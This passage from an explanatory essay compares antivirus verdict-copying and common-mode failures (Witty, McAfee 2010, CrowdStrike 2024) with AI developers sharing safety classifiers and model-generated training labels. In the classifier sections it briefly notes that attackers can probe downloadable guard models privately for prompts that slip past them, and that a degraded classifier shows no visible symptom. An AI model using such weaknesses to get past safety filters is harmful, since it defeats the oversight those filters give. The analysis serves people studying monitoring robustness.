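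A company that has the files but not the verdicts can still analyse them for itself. But the rule did nothing to stop companies that joined from copying, since they still received everyone else's verdicts. Its main aim was to stop companies from taking without giving. A useful side effect was that members' verdicts appeared in public, where anyone could record which engine changed its verdict first.

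### Tracking 65 engines for a year

Zhu, Shi and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (USENIX Security, 2020). They chose 14,423 Windows programs that users first sent to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until 30 September 2019 and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

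The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. About 68% of these changes were part of reversals in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. A single scan can therefore mislead, yet 104 of the 115 academic papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed relied on one.

To find engines that moved together, they compared the engines' histories on each file, week by week. Under their strictest criterion, 16 engines fell into five groups:

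| Group | Known connection |
|---|---|
| GData, ESET, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, eScan | None given for the group as a whole |
| Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines | McAfee owned two of the four |
| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine |
| Avast, AVG | The companies merged in 2016 |
| Two K7 engines | Same company |

In the group of six, an average pair had nearly identical histories on 98% of the files. That figure overstates the similarity, because no more than one engine flagged 6,975 of the files on any day, and even unrelated engines would mostly agree on those. But even if every difference fell among the other 7,448 files, the pair would still match on about 96% of them. The rarely flagged files therefore don't explain the similarity, which existed more than two years after VirusTotal's new rule.

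Zhu and colleagues also looked for leaders and followers. They measured engine A's influence on engine B as the share of A's changes that B repeated for the same file within seven days. No engine led all the others. Ikarus had the most influence overall for changes in which an engine began to flag a file, although in 2010 it had flagged Panda's test file sixteen days after Kaspersky. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit followed many other engines.

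This measure has a serious weakness, because an engine that changes its verdicts constantly will often follow another engine by coincidence. AegisLab made the most changes, 359,221, or about 25 per file and one every 16 days for each file. F-Secure made the second most. A fairer score would subtract the number of matches expected from an engine's usual rate of change. The roles were also unstable, since the same four engines became leaders when Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,071 Android apps.

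The results are more informative about how errors get corrected. An engine that withdrew a detection was more likely to be following one that had just withdrawn its own than one that had never flagged the file. This fits the history of Panda's test file, which 18 engines still flagged in June 2010. If firms react mainly to changes in other firms' labels, the many engines that were right from the start do little to correct the others' errors.

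### Why agreement does not prove copying

Engines that never consult each other will still agree most of the time. If two engines each detect 90% of malware and their errors are independent, both flag 81% of it and both miss 1%, so they agree on 82%. In general, with detection rates p and q:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This creates a problem for the largest study of how much of the agreement between antivirus engines comes from direct links, such as copying, licensing or common ownership. In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) examined 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016, covering 93 engines. Their method gives each engine a weight, multiplies the weights of each pair, and adds up several such sets of products to account for as much of the agreement as possible. About 61% of the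 agreement fitted this pattern. Joyce and colleagues concluded that direct links explain less than people in the industry believed.

But the formula for independent engines is also a sum of two such products. The method could therefore attribute agreement to direct links even if the engines had no connection, so 61% is not an estimate of copying. Joyce and colleagues also write that Zhu's group found widespread copying. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious, noting that two engines might both follow an outside blacklist, one more slowly than the other.

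The study by Joyce and colleagues is more useful for showing how quickly the relationships between engines changed. Average agreement between engines rose from about 58% to 68% in early 2009, when fourteen engines left VirusTotal. It also changed sharply at times when the set of engines stayed the same, so a correlation measured in one year may be a poor guide to the next year's.

When two antivirus engines agree on a file, the timing of their verdicts narrows down the explanations, because an engine cannot copy a verdict that does not exist yet. Planting a false detection also rules out the possibility that both engines are right.

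| Reason for agreement | Typical timing | Reaction to a false detection planted at the other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | Either may be first | None |
| One licenses the other's engine | Same day, or after a regular delay | Flags the file |
| Both use the same samples or blacklist | Close together, in either order | None, unless the shared source adopts the error |
| One copies the other | The copier is usually second | Flags the file after a delay |

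When a licensed product receives its signatures late, even a planted detection does not fully distinguish licensing from copying. The name an engine gives the file can help, as it did with Panda's test file, and so can any public contracts between the firms.

Engines can also share a method without copying each other's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues made 80 harmless files with tools that disguise a program's code. Legitimate publishers also use these tools. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the files, and a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The rates were similar on the first and last days of scanning, so copying that developed over time cannot explain most of the errors. Many engines apparently treated the disguise as a sign of malware.

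### What combining engines adds

If antivirus engines made unrelated errors, a customer or researcher could remove most of those errors by requiring several engines to agree. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 120 disguised samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. When they compared these samples with 156 ordinary harmless files, it worked well to count a file as malicious if at least a set number of engines flagged it, for any number from 2 to 15.

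Requiring a minimum number of engines to agree worked badly with the 80 disguised harmless files. To make sure that at least 95% of the files they counted as malicious really were, Zhu and colleagues had to require at least 45 of the 65 engines to flag a file, and this caught only about half of the ransomware. Using only nine engines that other researchers considered reputable worked hardly any better. Several of the nine, including Microsoft's and Symantec's, flagged most of the disguised harmless files.

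Zhu and colleagues recommend treating engines with correlated verdicts as redundant votes and giving each of them less weight. Few researchers had done anything similar. In 50 of the 115 papers Zhu and colleagues surveyed, a single engine's verdict was enough to label a file malicious. A higher threshold does not solve the problem by itself, because even if a rule requires six engines to agree, all six could belong to the group that includes BitDefender and GData.

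## When the shared protective software is itself the fault, 2004 to 2024

Antivirus engines and firewalls can damage the computers they protect. They read almost everything that arrives from outside and have more power over the machine than most other software, so an attacker can gain a great deal by exploiting a flaw in them. The Witty worm exploited such a flaw in 2004. Protective software can also fail without an attacker, usually because of a bad update, as McAfee's software did in 2010 and CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

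### The Witty worm

The American company Internet Security Systems (ISS) sold firewall products under the names RealSecure and BlackICE. Several shared a module that inspected the traffic of particular applications, including the chat program ICQ. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, explain that this module treated certain incoming packets as replies from an ICQ server, and that its code for reading them contained buffer overflows. A single packet could take over the machine without any action by its user, because the firewall had to read the packet to inspect it.

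The security firm eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004. Ten days later, eEye and ISS announced it, and ISS released corrected versions. The Witty worm appeared the next evening. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, overwrote a random part of its own hard disk, and repeated both steps until somebody restarted it or it crashed for good. Within about 45 minutes the worm had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines, at most 12,000.

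The worm also had a head start. It had infected 110 machines after ten seconds, far too many to have found by random guessing, so its author must have had a list of targets or a stock of machines captured earlier. At the peak, an average infected machine sent 970 packets a second. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double about every four minutes, according to the formula for Slammer's spread, so starting from 110 machines instead of one shortened the outbreak's early growth by roughly half an hour.

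Witty showed that running less common software did not keep users relatively safe from worms, although Shannon and Moore write that those users had thought it did. Among ISS's customers, the vulnerable module was as much a monoculture as Windows was in the wider world, and a fast worm could find them even though they were only about one in 360,000 possible internet addresses. The economic argument that attackers neglect small targets doesn't apply well here either, because it depends on attackers wanting income from the machines, and Witty destroyed its victims' disks.

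ISS's small market share limited the damage. Slammer infected at least six times as many machines because more machines had the flaw it used. A product's rarity can therefore reduce the total damage when it fails, but not the damage to its users.

Witty's victims had all installed a firewall, and they had only about a day to install the patch. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to patch their own machines was not viable. The same risk exists today in much more common software. *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's antivirus product that gave attackers full control of the computer.

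### McAfee's 2010 update

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a signature update to detect Wecorl, malware that attacks Windows system files. The signature also matched a genuine system file, svchost.exe, on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. McAfee's software quarantined the file, which Windows needs to run properly. According to Microsoft (2010), affected machines restarted repeatedly and sometimes showed a blue error screen. Others lost their network connection.

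The usual check against known clean files should have caught this, since every copy of Windows XP includes svchost.exe. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* quotes McAfee as saying that a recent change to its test environment had let the faulty update out.

McAfee would not say exactly how many computers had failed, only that it was less than half of one per cent of its business customers. Outside guesses went as high as 300,000 machines. That is compatible with McAfee's figure, since half of one per cent of the 60 million business users it claimed is 300,000.

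Some customers fared much worse than the average. Infopackets' *McAfee Update Crashes 'Hundreds of Thousands' XP PCs* reports that the University of Michigan's medical school lost 8,000 of its 25,000 computers and that police in Lexington, Kentucky, had to write their reports by hand. An organisation that had standardised on the affected version of Windows could lose most of its computers on the same day.

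Repairs were slow because technicians had to visit the machines. One security executive estimated an average of 30 minutes of manual work per computer. At that rate, the medical school's repairs would take 4,000 hours, or about two years' work for one person. In the comments on DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, an administrator whose network was not yet affected described setting the antivirus software to skip svchost.exe. That might have prevented the false positive, but the software would also have missed a real infection of that file.

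### The fault in CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor every process and stop malware that starts before ordinary programs do. A failure in the kernel can crash the whole machine, whereas a failure in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

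CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code through new releases. Between releases, it sends out data it calls Rapid Response Content, which describes patterns of suspicious behaviour for the existing code to look for. A Rapid Response Content update caused the outage on 19 July 2024.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying mistake to a sensor release five months earlier, in February, which added a new type of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing input.

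On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

The company had several checks that could have caught the mistake:

- An automated validator examined the new patterns, but it compared them with the definition, which wrongly promised 21 inputs, and not with the code.
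- The automated tests during development used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March used one pattern of the new type, and CrowdStrike did not repeat it for later patterns.
- The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it.

CrowdStrike had also released four earlier patterns of this type without trouble, and its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) cites those successes as one reason for trusting the new ones. But none of the four used the 21st field, so they all repeated the same incomplete test. The checks had a common-mode failure of their own, so more tests with wildcards would not have helped.

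### Why it reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike installed new sensor releases on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and then offered them to everyone. Customers could also keep some machines one or two versions behind. None of these safeguards applied to Rapid Response Content, which was meant to respond to new threats quickly and went to all sensors at the same time.

The company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate. That averages about 109,000 a minute, more than Slammer infected in total. The update didn't have to search for vulnerable machines as a worm does, because the vendor's update channel already connected to them.

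Withdrawing the update protected machines that had been switched off, but it could not repair those that had crashed, because they crashed again before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and if the disk was encrypted they first needed that machine's recovery key. By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were online again. USENIX (2024) compared the outage with one at the monitoring company Datadog in March 2023, when an automatic update also spread worldwide quickly and left machines unable to recover without help from their operators.

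The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that other people depended on. Delta Air Lines reported about 7,000 cancelled flights, 1.3 million affected customers and at least $500 million in losses, according to *The Monoculture Tax* (2026). An insurer estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, lost $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states that the company and an outside reviewer found that an attacker could not have exploited the bug. The ISS flaw behind Witty let an attacker run code on the machine, while CrowdStrike's bug could only make it crash.

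### What staged rollout can catch

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields, made the sensor check the length of the list, and began testing every new pattern. It also began releasing Rapid Response Content in stages. An update now goes first to a small group of machines, called canaries, and if these keep working, it goes to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike pauses after each group to look for problems and can withdraw the update at any stage. Customers can also decide when and where to install it.

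If the update had gone first to 1% of the affected devices, with a pause before the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The pause could have been short, since the sensor crashed Windows the next time it received a message of the relevant kind.

However, staged rollout only catches a fault that appears during the pause. The mismatch between 20 and 21 fields had already passed through one staged rollout, in the February sensor release, because nothing in that release triggered it. Staging the code did not help until CrowdStrike also staged the data.

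Staged rollout also catches a fault only if the people monitoring it can see the fault. CrowdStrike lists crashes, sudden increases in false positives and poor performance as the problems its stages should reveal. The list does not include missed attacks, which would be hard to see because a sensor that has stopped recognising some attack reports nothing unusual. An AI safety classifier that lets more harmful text through after a model update would likewise report nothing unusual.

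### The monoculture argument returns

The outage revived the 2003 debate over software monoculture. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* traced the warning to *CyberInsecurity*. Geer, the report's lead author, wrote that there was "nothing new to be said" about the outage.

Others blamed the market. In *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and the Digital Monoculture* (2024), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called on regulators to break up "digital monocultures". Raghavan and Schneier argued in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024) that companies had sacrificed resilience because spare capacity and slow, careful work do not pay in the short term. Schneier had come to doubt the value of diversity by 2010, but was now worried again about single points of failure.

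Roslyn Layton took the other side in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (2024), opposing government intervention and favoring better engineering, including gradual rollouts and testing with AI.

Customers of rival security products were unaffected, as were Mac and Linux machines, and both sides could use this fact. It shows that security software was not a monoculture in the way operating systems were in 2003. But it also supports the claim that diversity limits a common-mode failure, since more than 99% of Windows machines kept working, mainly because they did not have CrowdStrike's sensor.

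A limit of 50% per company, like the one proposed for operating systems in 2003, would have changed nothing in the 2023 market for securing PCs and similar devices as a whole. Slashdot's *It's Not Just CrowdStrike* quotes a Financial Times report that three companies together held half of that market, with Microsoft and CrowdStrike by far the largest. Concentration was higher among large companies, and the Washington Examiner reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 commonly combined Falcon with Windows Server.

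An organisation can diversify without waiting for regulators, but the benefit depends on how it arranges the products. Suppose that two security products each have an independent 1% chance per year of a bad update that crashes every machine running them:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing any machines | Chance of losing all | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product on every machine | 1% | 1% | 1% |
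| Each product on half the machines | about 2% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Both products on every machine | about 2% | about 2% | about 2% |

Running both products on the same machine catches the most malware, because an attack has to get past both, but it also causes the most crashes, because either product can bring the machine down. Splitting the machines between the products involves the same trade-off as splitting them between operating systems. A hospital that can operate with half its computers might accept that trade-off. An airline that needs both check-in and crew scheduling to work gains less, unless each half of its machines can handle both.

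### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft met with its competitors in security software in September 2024. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that the companies agreed that customers benefit from a choice of products, and discussed shared rules for releasing updates safely. Microsoft also began work that month on a way for security products to do more outside the kernel, according to Cimpanu's *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026). A Microsoft executive told CRN that dozens of vendors had sent in specifications, some of them hundreds of pages long (*Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*).

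The result, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes it as an interface that lets a security product, running as an ordinary program, monitor files and processes and specify what Windows should block. If the product or one of its rules causes a problem during startup, Windows has ways to recover. Eight products will use the platform, starting with Bitdefender's and Sophos's in late 2026. Falcon is due to follow in early 2027.

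The move is only partial. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, so some of Falcon's code will presumably stay there. Leaving the kernel also doesn't prevent every serious failure. A product that is allowed to block or remove files can still disable Windows by mistaking a system file for malware, as McAfee's did, although the new recovery functions may make the repair easier.

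The platform is also a new shared part, so a flaw in Microsoft's interface could affect all eight products, including those a customer bought separately to guard against a mistake in any one of them. The added risk is probably modest, because all eight already depended on the Windows kernel, where a flaw would have been at least as serious.

### How long to wait before installing an update

Delaying updates protects a company from a faulty update but leaves it exposed longer to flaws in the software it already runs. A company that waited an hour and a half before installing CrowdStrike's update would have lost no machines, while one that waited two days to install ISS's fix could have lost every machine with the flaw.

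A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let b be the chance that an update is faulty, and h the chance per day that an attacker strikes a machine that does not have the update yet. Assume that a crash and a break-in do equal harm, and that somebody else will discover any fault during the wait. Waiting T days is then worthwhile if:

b > hT

If one update in 1,000 is faulty and the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, waiting is worthwhile for up to ten days. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000, the limit falls to one day. If a break-in also does ten times as much damage as a crash, the limit is a little over two hours.

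AI seems to be raising h by helping attackers to exploit flaws sooner. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls routinely waiting, as chief information officer of Chicago, for patches to "bake in" elsewhere before installing them, and writes that organisations can no longer wait. Patching quickly also carries risk. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of outages that November. The government and the companies said the outages had no known link to each other or to a cyberattack. The US director of national intelligence attributed one of them, at the National Security Agency, to the patching of flaws that AI had helped to find.

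## What AI developers share: safety classifiers and the labels that train them

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed only machines that ran CrowdStrike's sensor. The reach of a flaw in an AI safety classifier likewise depends on how many products use that classifier or another made from the same parts. Those parts include the model, the written rules it applies and the labels used to train it.

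### Classifiers that anyone can download

Several large companies publish guard models that anyone can download and run. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the base models and training data of many of them. The table below combines that list with newer details from the developers, including IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026).

| Family | Version | Built on | Training data |
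|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Llama Guard 4, 2025 | Llama 4 | In-house, partly reused from Llama Guard 3 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 text version | Gemma 2 | Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and in-house data |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | Qwen3 | 1.19 million in-house samples |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 4.1, April 2026 | Granite | Human labels and synthetic data |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 2025 | gpt-oss | In-house |
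| Nemotron Content Safety (NVIDIA) | 3.5, June 2026 | Google's Gemma 3 | A dataset that NVIDIA released with the model |

A classifier released by one company may be built on another company's model. NVIDIA's newest classifier is a modified Google model, and *HaloGuard 1.0*, from the American company Astroware, is a modified Alibaba model. A customer who combines NVIDIA's filter with Google's to get an independent check is therefore using two related models.

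Classifiers can also share a definition of harm. Llama Guard 4 uses a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons, with one addition, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model. The standard categories in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* come from Aegis 2.0, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, according to its model card. If a list leaves out some kind of harm, every classifier that uses it may miss that harm, even if all the training labels are correct.

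Each developer using gpt-oss-safeguard supplies a written policy, and the model classifies text according to it. Two products that run the same model can therefore classify the same message differently, though there is less variation if they also share the policy. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, and developers who copy them unchanged also copy their gaps. OpenAI invites developers to adapt these policies and notes that they do not reflect the full extent of its own safeguards.

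### Hosted filters and common tools

Developers can also send text to a filter that another company runs, such as OpenAI's moderation service or the filters on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 filters, including these services and downloadable models. On examples based on the rules of messaging platforms, Microsoft's filter caught 12.7% of the unsafe items, Amazon's caught 27.9%, and a downloadable model called WildGuard caught 85.1%. The cloud filters may have done badly partly because their makers designed them for different rules. But all customers who rely on the same standard filter still share its misses.

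Cloud platforms distribute other companies' classifiers too. Microsoft's catalogue offers Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, and NVIDIA hosts the larger Llama Guard 4. Choosing a different cloud provider therefore does not guarantee a different classifier.

The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) distributes shared tools more deliberately. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded it in 2025, and it has $27 million in funding, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Its Model Community offers gpt-oss-safeguard and smaller models from Zentropi and Musubi. In June 2026, ROOST released Coop 1.0, free child-safety software for online platforms. Unlike VirusTotal, which passes on other firms' verdicts on particular items, ROOST provides tools for reaching a verdict.

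### How widely developers use them

There is little evidence of how many products depend on any of these filters. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports nearly 36,000 downloads of three early versions of Granite Guardian. Those downloads show interest, but they don't measure deployment, because an automated test may download the same model hundreds of times, while a model downloaded once may screen messages for millions of people.

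Geer and his colleagues had market-share figures for Windows, but there appear to be none for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or the hosted services. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy, not how widely classifiers are used, and a listing in a cloud catalogue shows only that customers can get a model. It is therefore unclear whether any one classifier is common enough to count as a monoculture.

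### Why developers share

Training a small classifier takes little computing. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* took eight hours on two NVIDIA processors. Labels take more work, at least when people write them. For Aegis 2.0, 12 annotators produced 86,736 annotations. At a minute each, these would take one person about nine months of full-time work, not counting any checking.

Many developers do not have enough examples to label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model to developers who have too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk on their platform. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* mentions expensive commercial vendors as another difficulty for those trying to keep their platforms safe.

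Sharing is clearly worthwhile for a small firm that would otherwise have no filter. A filter that misses 5% of harmful items still stops the other 95%, no matter how many competitors use it. The argument for sharing is weaker for a firm that already has one filter and wants a second to catch what the first misses, because a related filter may add little.

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that "closed systems concentrate risk". Publishing a model lets outsiders look for its errors, but if most developers then adopt it, the risk is concentrated again. Attackers can also download the model and search in private for a prompt that gets past the products relying on it.

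### Labels from GPT-4

The WildGuard classifier, which did well in Kang's test, is an early example of training on another model's labels. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote many of the prompts, several language models wrote answers, and GPT-4 labelled the results.

Rao and colleagues then had people label a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators on whether the prompt was harmful in 92% of items, but on whether the answer was harmful in 82%. The researchers took this as confirmation that the labels were of high quality. The training set contains 35,642 prompts with answers from this process. If the same 18% disagreement rate applies to all of them, most annotators would disagree with GPT-4's label on about 6,400 answers.

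Another 1,888 prompts came from real conversations, and OpenAI's moderation service labeled them. Rao and colleagues considered it unnecessary to audit these labels, much as an antivirus company might adopt another company's detections without examining the files.

*GLiGuard* presents a newer classifier trained on WildGuard's labels, unchanged, and describes those labels as human-annotated. GPT-4 produced the training labels, and people checked only a small sample of them, though people did label WildGuard's separate test set. In 2010, Panda Security found a similar loss of information among antivirus firms, which had turned competitors' suspicions into signatures for known malware.

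GLiGuard's developers also gave a later model, GPT-4.1, each item labelled unsafe, told it about the label, and asked it to choose one of 14 categories of harm. An item wrongly labelled unsafe therefore also got a specific category of harm, which made it look more carefully checked than it was. Panda's harmless test file got the name Bredolab in much the same way.

### Labels from people and a jury of models

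*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) relied more on people. Its prompts came from four existing collections, including HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022. Mistral 7B, a model with little safety training, wrote most of the answers. Mistral seldom refused harmful requests, so Google's Gemma 2 supplied 5,200 refusals. Each label was based on at least three annotations, and the annotators agreed about 74% of the time.

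The annotators judged whole conversations, but a classifier also needs labels for the answers alone. If most annotators called a conversation safe, Ghosh and colleagues labelled the answer safe. If most called it unsafe, the problem might be only in the prompt, so a vote of three language models decided the answer's label.

WildGuard's licence did not allow Ghosh and colleagues to use it directly, so they chose the jury of models and instructions whose verdicts best matched WildGuard's. WildGuard had been trained on GPT-4's labels, so some of GPT-4's labelling tendencies may have carried over into NVIDIA's labels, even though GPT-4 never judged NVIDIA's answers. A user of Aegis 2.0 could not tell this from the names of the three models in the jury.

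NVIDIA has built several later classifiers on this work. For one of them, *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated explanations of the labels in Aegis 2.0, and the new classifier was trained on those explanations. Training on explanations may improve a classifier when the labels are right, but if a label is wrong, the explaining model may generate a plausible reason for it, which the classifier then learns along with the label.

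*CultureGuard* (2025) describes another dataset that uses the Aegis 2.0 categories, with 386,000 samples in nine languages. NVIDIA used it as one source for its *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, a classifier released in March 2026. The classifier also drew on new human labels, and two language models, one from Google and one from Mistral, judged some of the synthetic examples.

### Labels from one family of models

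Qwen3Guard's training data depends less on other companies and more on other Qwen models. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), language models expanded a set of seed prompts, and people and several models wrote the answers. Models with safety training seldom write harmful answers, so the team used a Qwen model without that training to produce them.

Several versions of Qwen then voted on the labels. The team checked the resulting labels against a small hand-labelled set and got an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged. If both shares were 90%, one in ten unsafe items would have the wrong label.

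To reduce such errors, the team divided the data into two halves and used models trained on each half to relabel the other, with Qwen3-32B as a teacher. This can remove isolated mistakes, because a model trained on one half has not memorised the errors in the other half. It is less likely to remove a mistake that all Qwen models make, because the models that voted on the labels, the teacher and the finished classifier all belong to that family.

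### Prompts shared by five families

Competing companies have used some of the same prompts to build their classifiers. The HH-RLHF dataset contributed to the first Llama Guard and to ShieldGemma, according to TRACE, and to WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and Granite Guardian.

Reusing prompts is safer than reusing labels, because each developer can judge the prompts afresh. IBM used HH-RLHF prompts for Granite Guardian, but had its own and Mistral's models write new answers, which people at the data company DataForce then labelled. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports 7,000 prompt-answer pairs and says that, after an initial phase, IBM prioritised those its classifier was least sure about. This directs human effort to borderline cases but overlooks cases where the classifier is confidently wrong.

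New labels cannot make up for requests missing from a dataset. HH-RLHF predates the wide use of AI agents, so developers have to find examples of harmful agent behaviour elsewhere.

### The comparison with antivirus firms

The steps by which a verdict spreads are similar in the two industries.

| Step | Antivirus firms around 2010 | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the item | VirusTotal passes on a file | An older dataset or a language model supplies a prompt |
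| Adopting a verdict | A firm adds a detection that competitors already have | A developer takes a label from another model or dataset |
| Checking it | Some firms do not, or they wait for several engines to agree | People check a sample, or several models vote |
| Passing it on | Competitors see the new detection | Others train on the labels or use the new classifier as a judge |

Agreement serves as a check in both cases and has the same weakness. *DT-Guard* (2026) pooled about 1.9 million samples from existing sources and kept an old label when a language model's verdict matched it. If the old label came from a similar model, a match may only mean that both made the same mistake. *Protect* (2025) took the opposite approach, letting a language model overturn labels in public datasets and checking samples of its changes. This removes old errors but introduces the model's own.

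The main difference from antivirus copying is openness. Critics accused antivirus firms of copying quietly, and Kaspersky had to plant false detections to show it. AI developers deliberately take labels from other models and usually name those models in their papers, so anyone can trace the chains above. But the disclosure is incomplete, since most open safety models come without their training or evaluation data, according to NVIDIA's announcement of Nemotron 3.5.

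A single wrong label also does less damage than a wrong antivirus signature. The signature makes an engine flag a particular file every time, while one wrong label among a million may hardly change a classifier. Errors that follow a pattern, such as labelling every joke about men as harmful, are more dangerous because the classifier can learn the pattern and apply it to text that nobody has labelled. They are also harder to correct than a wrong signature, which an antivirus firm can delete within hours. An AI developer has to retrain the classifier, and people who downloaded the old version may keep using it.

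### How many labels are wrong

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuard's dataset, and the new labels matched the old ones for 72% of the prompts. The researchers had deliberately chosen prompts that a classifier found difficult, so the result does not mean that 28% of the whole dataset is wrong. The annotators also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the 28% must be cases on which reasonable people differ.

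In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) pooled 32,460 items from nine older datasets, including Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard's, and asked three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to relabel them. The models disagreed on 12,327 items (38%), which then went to human annotators. This figure overstates how often the models disagreed about safety, because they also had to agree on the category of harm. Mo and colleagues call the result a human-annotated benchmark, although they accepted the models' unanimous labels for the other 62% of items.

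A label can also become wrong when somebody reuses it for a different purpose. In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, annotators marked the safer of two answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o-mini judged the preferred answers on their own, it found 82.2% of them unsafe. The annotators may have been right every time, since both answers in a pair can be harmful. A developer who reads "safer" as "safe" would train a model on tens of thousands of bad examples.

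Labels on prompts have a similar problem. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared them with labels on the whole exchange for 1,050 prompt-answer pairs. The two matched for only about 57% to 63%, depending on who judged, because a model may refuse a harmful request or answer it harmlessly. Copying the prompt's label onto the exchange would therefore mislabel about two pairs in five. The jury in Aegis 2.0 was meant to avoid a closely related mistake.

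The problem also affects video. *SafeLens* (2026) shows examples from a reused set of videos. In one, an automatic system had labelled a video with unverified medical claims as safe. These examples illustrate the problem but do not give an error rate.

### What wrong labels do to test scores

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with the labels in their English tests, and judged the label wrong in 731 of them (51.5%). Most of the wrong labels marked harmless prompts, such as "Tell me a joke about men", as harmful. These errors accounted for about 77% of the classifier's apparent misses, while only 3% of its apparent false positives were label errors. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

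The developers had an interest in this result and judged the cases by their own rules. They also reviewed only the cases where the classifier and the label disagreed, so the corrections could only improve the score. If both were wrong in the same way, the case still counted as a success. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures conservative, but missing these shared errors may make them too favourable.

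Even so, the examples show that tests can penalise correct verdicts and reward shared mistakes, as antivirus tests did when they contained clean files.

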